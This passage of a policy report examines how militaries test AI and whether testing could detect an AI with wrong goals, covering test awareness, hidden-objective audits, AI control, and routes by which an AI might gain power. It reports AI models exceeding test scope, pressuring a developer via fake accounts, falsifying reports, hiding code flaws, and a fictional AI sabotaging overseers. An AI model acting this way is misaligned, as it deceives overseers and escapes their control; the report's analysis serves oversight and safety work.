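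Purges may also make the data used to train military AI less reliable, because an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready when it isn't. The leadership knows that false reporting happens, since military disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Lim found well over a hundred articles that discussed AI and data integrity together, but none that linked bad data to officers' fear of telling the truth. The problem would mostly affect systems that advise commanders, since a missile that recognises ships from radar images, for example, doesn't depend on readiness reports.

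### China's testing rules and what it has fielded

China has tightened its testing rules, at least on paper. Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022) announced a 56-article set of rules for testing and assessing equipment, which took effect that February. In Chan's *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules*, a Beijing analyst said the main purpose was to give the PLA the final decision because it uses the weapons. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) reported a further 49 articles of rules, which cover quality control and acceptance and took effect in March 2025.

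Giving soldiers more say than manufacturers is an improvement. But a military can also judge its own weapons too kindly, as the US Army did with the Sergeant York gun. China has no equivalent of the independent American test office, and its military testers ultimately answer to the commission that Xi chairs. Bresnick's articles can't show whether the 2022 rules helped, because most of the period they cover predates them.

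China's declared policy is cautious. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government says that weapons must stay under human control and that it will not join an AI arms race. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, interprets the white paper partly as an attempt to shape international rules. In September 2024, China declined to endorse a non-binding plan for responsible military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul. According to The Washington Times (2025), Larry Wortzel, a former US military attaché in Beijing, argues that Chinese military writings contradict Xi Jinping's promises of responsible use of AI.

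The PLA paraded unmanned forces through Beijing in September 2025. In January 2026, state television reported that researchers at a military university had tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a study of thousands of PLA requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024, and Lim reports that such requests cover targeting, cyber operations and advice for commanders. These requests show what the PLA wants to buy, but not whether the products arrived or passed tests.

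Wang and colleagues found reports of People's Liberation Army (PLA) units in several parts of China using AI to manage warehouses. For AI that speeds up attacks or coordinates groups of weapons, they found only concepts in PLA publications and no published results from use. The PLA may be holding back systems it doesn't trust, the systems may not work yet, or the PLA may be keeping successful ones secret.

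### Russia's policy and practice

Russia accepts human control in principle but interprets it loosely. In papers for UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have said that people should keep control but need not directly control each attack. They say a state could instead limit a weapon's targets, area and operating time, or keep the ability to switch it off. This is fairly close to the American position. Russia also opposes a new treaty, and in December 2024 it was one of three countries that voted against a UN resolution on these weapons, which 166 supported.

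Russia's conduct in Ukraine looks less restrained. One of its Molniya drones flew without an antenna, so nobody could have switched it off. Much of the evidence about such drones comes from Ukrainian officials who examine wreckage. They can establish what parts a drone carried more reliably than how often Russia uses it or how it was tested beforehand. They also have an interest in portraying Russia as reckless, though the missing antenna is hard to dismiss.

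An older case suggests that Russian testers find faults but that their findings may not keep a weapon out of service. Russia tested the Uran-9, a remote-controlled armed robot on tracks, in Syria. In 2018 a researcher at a defence ministry institute said publicly that operators had lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. It also struggled to fire while moving. Russia reportedly accepted it into service the following year. This is only one case, and the public record on Russian testing is too thin to show whether it is typical.

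### Britain and NATO

Britain has published more of its rules than China or Russia. The main ones are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Its cover note tells the armed forces to embrace AI "at pace" while assuring Parliament and the public that they are doing so safely. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability.

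Britain's JSP 936 covers much more than the US directive on autonomous weapons. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, explains that JSP 936 applies to digital systems as well as robots. Software that helps staff choose targets would therefore fall under the British rules even if it never became part of a weapon, whereas the US directive would not require senior review of it.

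The two countries also put responsibility in different places. American senior review takes place at the top of the Pentagon. In Britain, each major defence organisation has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers can follow many more systems than the American reviewers can, and can do so before the systems are finished. But they belong to the organisations that want the systems, while the American reviewers sit above the individual services.

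It is hard to tell how often the British rules stop anything. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a military ethics project, notes that the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public. Outsiders therefore can't see what result would count against a project. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* record a warning that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must cover training and technical assurance. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a research paper that found eight areas of difficulty in applying the rules, including managing evidence.

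Britain is also under pressure to move quickly. Its 2025 defence review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors to weapons so that forces can strike sooner. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that recent reforms have sped up buying but don't necessarily address how AI differs from other purchases, including the specialist judgment needed to tell whether it works as intended.

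NATO's rules are looser, because the alliance mostly relies on its members' forces and can't order them to reject a weapon. In 2021 it adopted six principles for AI, including reliability and "governability", which are also among the Pentagon's five. In March 2025 it bought a version of Maven for its own military headquarters. NATO said the purchase took only six months and was one of the quickest in its history. That speed doesn't prove NATO skipped any checks, and the Americans had already used Maven for years. But NATO can't learn everything about how its own staff will use the system from the Americans' experience.

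### A shared interest in weapons that obey

Caution about machines that don't follow orders protects the army that owns them, whereas most arms control requires a country to give up something useful for other people's sake. A Chinese general doesn't need to trust Washington or care about Western ethics to dislike a missile battery that doesn't follow his orders. This self-interest is the best reason to expect some caution everywhere, and the Chinese journals support it. One nuclear system that didn't follow orders could destroy its owner's country, and in November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

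Militaries have less interest in caution when somebody else suffers the consequences. Russia, for example, loses very little if a cheap drone kills people beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Militaries' interest is also weaker when disobedience is hard to see. If an AI adviser tells a leader what he hopes to hear, he may think it is more obedient than the rest of his staff.

Believing that a rival is ahead can then lead a military to field an AI it would otherwise have kept testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defence minister expects a 10 percent chance of war in the coming year. Fielding an untested AI would cut her chance of losing that war from 50 percent to 30 percent, but it carries a 3 percent chance of a failure as bad as defeat. Over a hundred such years, fielding it would on average prevent two defeats and cause three disasters, so she waits for the tests. Then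 her intelligence service reports that the enemy already has a similar AI. She now puts her chance of losing a war at 90 percent without her own AI and 50 percent with it. Fielding it would prevent four defeats and still cause three disasters, so she goes ahead. The AI is no safer than before, and the intelligence report may be wrong.

Both sides seem capable of this mistake. Bresnick found that most of the Chinese authors he studied thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while many American experts fear that China is. Rong and Hu expected gaps between countries to make it very likely that somebody would deploy immature AGI weapons. Militaries with such fears probably still want obedient weapons, but that wish leads them to hope the system works rather than to wait.

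Bresnick suggests that the two governments discuss standards for testing military AI. Each could learn something about how careful the other is without revealing its own weapons. But better testing would also help a rival deploy reliable AI sooner, and a defence ministry that believes it is behind may not want to help.

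## Could military testing detect an AI with the wrong goals?

Waiting for test results before fielding an AI protects a military only against problems the tests can detect. Weapons testers are good at finding things that don't work, but an AI with the wrong goals may work very well until its goals and its users' goals call for different actions.

Suppose an army scores a supply AI on readiness reports. If the AI misreads spreadsheets, testers will see it perform badly. If it has learned to make the reports look good, they may see nothing wrong, because the easiest way to produce a good report is usually to fill the depots. The AI has reason to falsify the report instead only when shells are scarce and the report is easy to change. To detect the wrong goal, testers have to think of creating that situation, and then count the shells themselves instead of reading the report.

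A more capable AI might pass by recognising that it was in a trial. The laboratory agent that learned to go to a place instead of a coin couldn't do this, and it failed as soon as researchers moved the coin. A general-purpose language model has trained on a lot of writing about how language models are tested, so it may notice signs that it is being tested. Researchers call this test awareness. A test-aware agent that suspected a trial could go to the coin wherever researchers had put it.

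### How much do clean trials prove?

Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a system has the wrong goals. For simplicity, assume that a system with the right goals never misbehaves, and let q be the chance that one with the wrong goals gets through all its trials without misbehaving. By Bayes' rule, if the system never misbehaves in its trials, the chance that it has the wrong goals is 0.1q ÷ (0.1q + 0.9).

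If "bad" means a malfunction that shows up in 1 percent of trials, then after 300 trials q is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, and the officials' 10 percent falls to about 0.5 percent. If "bad" means an AI that behaves well whenever anyone tests it, q is 1 and the 10 percent doesn't change, however many trials testers run. Both test reports would show 300 trials and no failures, so an official couldn't tell from them which kind of danger remained.

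In many real cases, a model would probably recognise some trials but not others. The table is for a system with the wrong goals that would misbehave on 1 percent of real missions and 1 percent of the trials it fails to recognise.

| Share of trials the bad system recognises | Chance the system is bad after 300 clean trials | Clean trials needed to reach about 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 300 |
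| Half | 2.4% | 600 |
| 90 percent | 7.6% | 3,000 |
| All | 10% | No number is enough |

Well-chosen trials help much more than extra ones. Suppose testers of the supply AI arrange for shells to run short while the report is easy to change. If a bad AI would falsify the report half the time in that situation, and didn't recognise the test, five clean trials would lower the officials' estimate that the AI is bad from 10 percent to below 0.4 percent. That is better than 300 ordinary trials. But the testers must first guess what the wrong aim might be.

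The starting figure of 10 percent is invented, and many officials would start much lower. Whatever figure they start with, a trial that good and bad systems are equally likely to pass gives them no reason to change it.

### What do the official definitions cover?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines failure broadly enough to cover a weapon with the wrong goal, at least on a literal reading. The listed causes don't include a goal learned in training, but the list is open-ended and mentions "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a determined tester could probably argue that a wrong goal counts as a failure.

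The rest of the definition is less helpful. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing "unintended engagements to acceptable levels". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An AI planner that favoured targets because they burn visibly on camera might never cause one, since every target it chose could be a real enemy position that a commander had approved. It could still steadily neglect the positions that mattered more.

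Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". This requirement is their best reason to look for behaviour that nobody specified, but the department's glossary does not define the phrase, and the directive sets no method or pass mark for the analysis. A programme office could therefore spend a year on it or write only a few paragraphs.

The requirements that testers work from have a similar gap. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the non-AI parts of autonomous weapons. For the AI, he works with the Pentagon's AI office on testable requirements for the department's ethical principles. One of these principles, "governable", calls for an off switch, which helps only after a system has shown unintended behaviour.

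The White House's June 2026 memorandum came closer to addressing the problem. It defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A misaligned AI could meet that definition if the given conditions were those of the test. Controllability is also valuable, but it only helps if someone notices that the AI needs correcting.

The most relevant term is steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Few official military definitions mention both a system's internals and its objectives, and an official could use this one to justify a serious search for wrong goals. However, being able to shape a system doesn't guarantee a good result. The coin agent's makers shaped its behaviour, but it went to the wrong place. A tester might also check steerability by giving an AI ten different orders and seeing whether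 it followed them, and an AI that obeyed during tests would pass.

### Does a weapon have goals at all?

An engineer could reasonably object that most weapon software has no goals of this kind. Patriot follows rules that specialists wrote. A drone's image recogniser matches pictures to labels, and its guidance software keeps a chosen target in the centre of the frame. None of these systems can recognise that it is being tested, so none would behave differently because someone was watching. The usual trials suit such systems, and money for finding hidden objectives would be better spent on testing them with dust, decoys and bad weather.

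This objection is largely correct, and it applies to most publicly known autonomous weapons. But a narrow system can still learn the wrong goal, as the coin agent did. Some of the AI pilots that flew the Air Force's X-62A learned by trial and error in simulators. If one had learned to win by exploiting a habit of its simulated opponents, it would have learned something other than air combat. It would not hide this, though, so testers who varied the opponents would have a good chance of finding out.

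The objection is much weaker for general-purpose models, which the Pentagon wants to deploy within 30 days of their public release. These models can plan, write persuasively and recognise many kinds of test. They may never be part of a weapon, but an agent with its own goals can still supply targets to a missile battery that has no goals.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

AI developers have started looking for wrong goals directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described an exercise in which one group planted an objective in a language model and other teams tried to find it.

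The group trained a language model to seek high scores from a reward model, a program that rates answers during training in place of human judges. The group invented a set of errors for the reward model and taught the language model about them. One supposed error was that the reward model favoured recipes containing chocolate, so the language model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The language model also exploited errors that it had read about but had never been trained to exploit. The group also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

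Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to investigate the model. Three of them could examine its internal numbers and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, much as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

An audit like this can provide evidence that clean trials can't. If it finds a hidden objective three times in four and never raises a false alarm, a clean result cuts the officials' 10 percent estimate to about 2.7 percent. But the three-in-four rate comes from just four teams, which had been asked to look for something worrying in a model built to contain it. An objective that developed by accident might be harder to find. A military that buys a finished commercial model is also in much the same position as the team that failed.

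Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much a developer relies on knowledge that a customer doesn't have. The company argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. It bases this on experience with its earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, details of how it trained the current ones, and an alignment assessment. A customer could try to repeat only the assessment, and with less access.

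Anthropic is more cautious about misalignment that depends on context. It says in the report's limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. It raised its overall rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

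Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

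The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. Even so, the reviewers' reasoning should worry a military customer. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, that is no reason to trust a more capable one.

Outside specialists have no agreed test to offer the Pentagon either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has yet established how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken people's control or take it for themselves. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

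### When a model suspects a test

It is no longer rare for AI models to suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The figure doesn't show that the model had a hidden aim, or that its suspicion changed what it did. A sailor who suspects that a fire alarm is a drill may still do everything he would do in a real fire. But the figure does show that testers can count on few trials going unsuspected. If a bad model recognised 96 percent of its trials, and would misbehave in 1 percent of the rest, 300 clean trials would lower the officials' estimate from 10 percent to only about 9 percent. They would need about 7,500 clean trials to reach 0.5 percent.

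Test awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have helped, or the models may have known they were being tested. A weapons test office with less expertise and less access would find it even harder to determine the reason.

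The incident partly supports testing, because the testers caught the model misbehaving, although a test that counted only how often it retrieved the data would have missed this. But they had deliberately given it internet access, as they normally did in cyber tests at the time but no longer do. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders, but it also makes the test easier to recognise and gives the model fewer chances to do something unexpected.

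Military exercises contain many clues that an AI could use to recognize a test. For years, many US Army exercises have involved defending Atropia, an invented country that a language model could easily have read about. Testers can use real place names and old operational records instead, but the model may already know some of the outcomes. They could also run a new agent alongside staff during a real operation without acting on its advice. The agent would have fewer reasons to suspect a test, but it would have little opportunity to misuse authority because it could only give advice.

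Monitoring after deployment offers another chance to catch bad behaviour. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Testing agents for command posts

Agent Network, a system of AI agents launched in June 2026, searches intelligence and operational data and gives commanders options. The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for it. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked what current methods could establish about such systems. They identified 240 testing practices in 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists, but ran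 no trials of their own.

Richard and colleagues sorted the testing practices under eight headings, including performance, robustness, security, safety and teamwork with people. None covers whether a system has the right goal. Testers generally decide what the system should achieve when they design the test, and assume that it will keep pursuing that objective afterwards. The researchers conclude that current testing "lacks a criterion for goal drift", meaning a gradual departure from the assigned objective.

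One of their examples is an agent that coordinates several levels of command and reorders priorities as a campaign develops. If it moves fuel from a northern brigade to a southern one, it may have received new intelligence that justifies the move, or it may have misunderstood what the commander wants. The subordinate units start carrying out new tasks either way, so the two cases look the same from outside. A test that checked only whether the fuel arrived would pass the agent in both cases.

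Richard and colleagues suggest several improvements to testing. Testers can run an agent many times on the same task to learn how much its behavior normally varies, then investigate larger changes. They can record which memories, messages and tools the agent used, although these records show what was involved in a decision more reliably than what caused it. They can also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it and the current agent the same sample of real inputs, and look for differences.

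These methods suit an agent whose goals change in service. Comparing the agent with a frozen copy is much less useful if its goal was wrong from the start, because the copy has the same goal. The two would agree every week, and the comparison would look reassuring.

Checking every step an agent takes, rather than just its final answer, could help with both problems. The supply AI's report might look fine even though the record of its actions shows that it edited a stock count. Separate software can also block certain actions, such as moving ammunition without authorisation, whatever the agent's aim. This works for precise rules, but an instruction like "Support the main attack" is too vague for a program to enforce.

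Richard and colleagues think militaries can still support narrow claims about what an agent will do in a limited role, but not broad claims about a whole system's behaviour. They rely on public documents, so classified programmes may be further ahead. They also inferred most of the weaknesses in testing from how agents and testing methods work, and did not show in trials that the methods fail.

### What militaries know about distrust

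Armed forces have long experience of people who perform well while serving somebody else. Ana Montes was one of the US Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analysts on Cuba, and she spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years there. She won awards for her work and passed a polygraph test in 1994. A colleague reported his suspicions, but a security officer who interviewed her in 1996 found too little to act on. Investigators later learned that an unidentified spy for Cuba had visited the Guantánamo Bay naval base. They compared this and other clues with the agency's records, and the FBI arrested Montes in September 2001.

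Her performance reviews would never have exposed her. Good security officers know this, so they limit what each person can access, keep records of who opened what, and investigate when somebody's behaviour doesn't fit the job. In 2011 the US government ordered agencies with classified computer networks to set up insider-threat programmes, after an Army analyst had given hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks.

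Some AI safety researchers have adopted much the same attitude under the name "AI control". They ask whether safeguards would hold even if a model were trying to get around them, so they don't have to establish its goals first. A military may accept this more easily than a technology company, because officers with security clearances are used to being investigated as possible spies and don't usually resent it.

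Military test ranges could help too. At the Army's National Training Center in California, instruments record where vehicles go and what they shoot, and observers compare those records with what units thought had happened. Testers need the same kind of independent record to check an AI that may have learned to please its supervisors. They could let the supply AI run an exercise and have observers count the shells. If its reports were consistently more favorable than the count, and the errors all made the same people look good, someone should investigate what it had learned.

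Red teams can look for the conditions that bring out a wrong goal, such as a shortage, a conflicting order or the threat of replacement. Unlike a counterintelligence officer investigating a human suspect, they can copy the AI, offer the copies the same temptation thousands of times with small changes, and erase their memories between trials. With the right access, they can also examine what happens inside the model when it gives in.

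The two-person rule is harder to transfer to AI. For American nuclear weapons, it requires two authorised people, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. A human supervisor who doesn't understand an agent's work can't check it in this way. A second AI might understand the work but could share the first one's faults. Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on one or two underlying models can fail together for the same reason. They also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3 percent of the time alone. The second reviewer should at least come from a different developer, and testers should examine the pair as well as each model.

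Other methods depend on the suspect being human. Investigators look for debts, foreign contacts and sudden changes in lifestyle. They can compare an analyst with 50 colleagues, but 50 copies of one model will tend to look equally normal or equally strange. The threat of prison may deter a person, but there is no good reason to expect it to deter an AI.

Incident records may transfer best. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While collecting material to share with METR, it noticed that it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had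 flagged, and found no other case as serious. The fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August, partly because an outsider had asked for records.

The records weren't enough to establish what the models had been trying to do. In all four cases, the test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the real internet. A model that attacks what it takes to be a simulated network may be doing what its testers asked. Investigators have to reconstruct what the model had been told and how it responded to signs that the target was real. Military accident investigators do similar work when they reconstruct what a pilot could see.

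### What testers still need

The Pentagon has many of the right habits, but it would have trouble applying them to a commercial model it doesn't understand.

The biggest gap is access. To repeat what the successful teams did in 2025, testers would need a model's internal numbers and a good account of its training. The department has grounds to request these, since under its own "traceable" principle relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of an AI's development processes and data sources. Companies guard this information from competitors and spies, and they can fairly question whether it would be safe on another set of government computers.

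Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already let outsiders assess the risk from misaligned agents inside their companies, in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A military customer with a large contract could ask for something similar, perhaps with its auditors working at the developer's offices so that the model never leaves.

The developer also lacks records of how its model behaves in military use, which only the military has. Anthropic can't see how people use its model on the Pentagon's networks, so it could not include military conversations in a search like the one it ran in 2026. A proper investigation of a suspicious agent would probably need both the Pentagon's records and Anthropic's knowledge of how it trained the model, along with people cleared to examine them together.

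Few people can do this work, and AI companies pay them well. The White House memorandum tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers for AI specialists and to start building a reserve of outside experts. These measures serve broad purposes, and the memorandum doesn't set aside anyone to search for hidden objectives. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit such specialists. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts about auditing, monitoring and investigating AI systems. The Pentagon's operational test office has shrunk, and it also has to cover tanks, ships and missiles.

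Even good staff tend to test only what the requirements specify. The Sergeant York's evaluators could say exactly which contract specifications the gun had failed, but a tester who suspects that an AI has learned the wrong goal has no such specification to cite. The tester might base an argument on "unanticipated emergent behavior" or "steerability", but a programme manager with a deadline could dispute it.

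A specific requirement might oblige a programme to show that a general-purpose model behaves the same when it has little reason to suspect a test, and to give independent auditors enough access to search it for unintended objectives. The auditors should have to prove their skill first. A developer could plant objectives in several copies of a similar model, leave other copies alone, and see which objectives the auditors identified. If they found eight of ten, a clean report on the real model would be some evidence that it had no unintended objectives, though weaker evidence against objectives that nobody had thought to plant. The exercise would also help auditors practise finding faults that an enemy had planted.

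The search might not take long. The teams in 2025 had three days, which would fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. Preparing the planted copies would take longer, so the developer would have to begin before it released the model. The Pentagon would also have to be willing to miss its target when the auditors found something they couldn't explain.

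## Which routes to power would military caution block?

A military that can't tell that an AI has the wrong goal may still limit the damage by keeping the AI away from weapons, networks and decisions. How well this works depends on how the AI would gain power. The strictest rules cover weapons, but an AI could also gain power by advising officers, working on their networks or writing their software, or it could gain power somewhere the armed forces don't control.

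The table gives rough ratings of the American checks on each route. The ratings are for a capable misaligned AI, and most would be higher for an AI that merely malfunctions.

| Route | Main military check | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that choose their own targets | Senior review and operational testing | Fairly strong, unless officials waive the review |
| Planning and targeting software | General testing rules and the judgment of its users | Weak once users follow its advice by habit |
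| Agents on networks or with cyber tools | Security approval, isolation, limited permissions | Moderate at first, weaker as permissions grow |
| AI that writes military code | Human review of critical changes | Moderate for accidental flaws, weak for disguised ones |
| Power gained outside the armed forces | None | Caution can only keep forces able to act without the AI |

### Weapons that choose their own targets

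Most autonomous weapons have no goals of their own, so the danger is that a more general AI might direct many of them at once. Today that would take many people's cooperation. According to CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy*, a single small attack drone in Ukraine typically needs three to six people to hit its target. At that rate, a thousand simultaneous strikes would need 3,000 to 6,000 people, and some of them might notice that the orders were strange. If the drones chose their own targets, an AI that controlled the orders would need far fewer people to cooperate.

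Forethought's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups makes the same point about human plotters. Plotters have always needed soldiers, who can refuse to take part, and machines that replace soldiers remove that obstacle. The paper proposes that militaries buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Both rules would also help against a misaligned AI, if the second applied to AI commanders as well as human ones. Buying from several suppliers would help less if their models shared a fault.

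Senior review therefore protects against takeover mainly by keeping people involved in the use of force. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also describes militaries as often conservative about new capabilities. But it adds that what they adopt depends on how confident they are in the technology, and that they can become overconfident.

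Nuclear weapons probably have the strongest protection. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre worries about automation because of what he calls the "always/never dilemma": a nuclear weapon should always work when a leader authorises it and never work otherwise. For ordinary weapons, trials that count hits mostly test whether the weapon works when authorised. They are less suited to detecting whether an AI could gain the power to direct those weapons without authorisation.

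### Planning and targeting software

A commander can reject a plan only if he sees it. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) points out that commanders who use AI respond to priorities the software has set, not to unfiltered information. Suppose a planning AI considers 20 ways to defend a city and shows the commander three. If it has learned to favour plans that give it more control over communications, all three may give it that control, and the commander won't know about the other 17.

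Officers reject some of the advice, but that doesn't help much either. If they turn down one recommendation in 20 for reasons unrelated to the AI's aim, a harmful recommendation still has a 95 percent chance of acceptance. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that tools that reduce officers' mental workload also tempt them to hand over their judgment.

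Advisory AI faces weaker formal checks than weapons do. The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires all AI that national security agencies adopt, including advisory software, to be controllable. It also ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems, due in early September. The Senate's stalled defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. Annett and Giordano want military doctrine to specify where AI may inform or speed up a commander's decision. They also want officers trained to recognise advice that conflicts with an operation's purpose. That training would be most useful to officers who still had some information the AI hadn't selected.

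### Should the software count as a weapon?

In the CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a way to extend the stricter checks to some of this software. They argue that Directive 3000.09 already defines an autonomous weapon by what it does rather than what it is made of. If a program combines sensor reports, picks a target and sends a drone to destroy it without further human intervention, the program has selected and engaged the target, even if the drone did little more than fly where it was told. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is built into a munition or is the software that commands one.

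This would close the gap that arises when an AI directs an attack but each of its weapons looks semi-autonomous. Unless an exemption applied, the program would need the same senior review and testing as the Army's imaginary tank-hunting drone. Testers might still miss a wrong goal, but they would be examining the system that made the decisions.

The proposal is less clear about software that only gives advice. The proposed definition would probably leave out a program that can't launch anything until an officer approves its target, because it does not engage targets by itself. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that might include the supply AI, since shells kill people, and agents that attack computer networks, which the directive now excludes. Officials could not give all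 of these a careful senior review without far more staff. Just Security suggests a milder change, keeping the Pentagon's basic definitions but clarifying how they apply to AI that plans and carries out several steps of an attack.

Bondar and Mande's main aim is to get the military to build one layer of software that can direct drones from every service, rather than to slow the military down. With that layer, an Army surveillance drone could, for example, find a target for a Navy attack drone. The services are now building separate systems that often work badly together. This wastes money and would be a serious handicap in a war, but it also limits how much force one faulty program could direct. If the Pentagon built the common layer, it would have much more reason to adopt the stricter definition, because a single mistaken approval could affect all the services.

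### Networks, secrets and code

An agent with network access could gain influence without controlling a weapon. It might read what officers write about it, change records or copy itself to another system. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre says he expects AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, partly because events there already move at machine speed. Isolation and limited permissions would restrict such an agent, but Army Cyber Command plans to loosen the limits on its agents.

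The Pentagon also plans to use AI to classify documents and handle military secrets, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). According to the memo behind the plan, outdated procedures cause "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. Faster classification could be an improvement, since people often can't use information that somebody has needlessly classified. But if nobody reviewed the AI's markings, it could restrict a report about its own errors, and the people who most needed to read the report might never learn of it. People who can open every file could guard against this with little effort by reviewing a random sample of the AI's decisions.

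AI-written code could introduce a flaw into systems that are otherwise well protected. Senior officials might approve the Army's tank-hunting drone, for example, without knowing that an AI had hidden a weakness in the software that receives its orders. Under the Pentagon's new instruction, AI-written code goes through the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by people. Harper reports that reviewers must look for subtle bugs and logical errors, and that developers should learn the common weaknesses of AI-written code. These measures are good preparation for accidental flaws, but an AI deliberately hiding a flaw would have reason to avoid the common ones.

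Even so, a misaligned AI would take a risk by planting flaws in software. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of deliberate flaws, and an AI puts one in each of 20 programs. There is an 88 percent chance that at least one gets through, but on average the reviewers find 18. If they treat these as unrelated bugs, they fix them and carry on using the AI. But if somebody compares them and notices that all 18 would let an outsider take control, the attempt has failed badly. The Pentagon now requires records of which model helped to write each piece of software, and these would make that comparison easier.

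### An AI that gains power elsewhere

In AI 2027, the best-known story of an AI takeover, the military plays an important part, but only late. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published this fictional forecast about an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, in April 2025. They wrote two endings and say they are not particularly attached to the details. The takeover ending goes roughly as follows.

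OpenBrain uses 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 for research and puts it in charge of the company's cybersecurity. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work that might expose its aims. They ask to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese company is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people.

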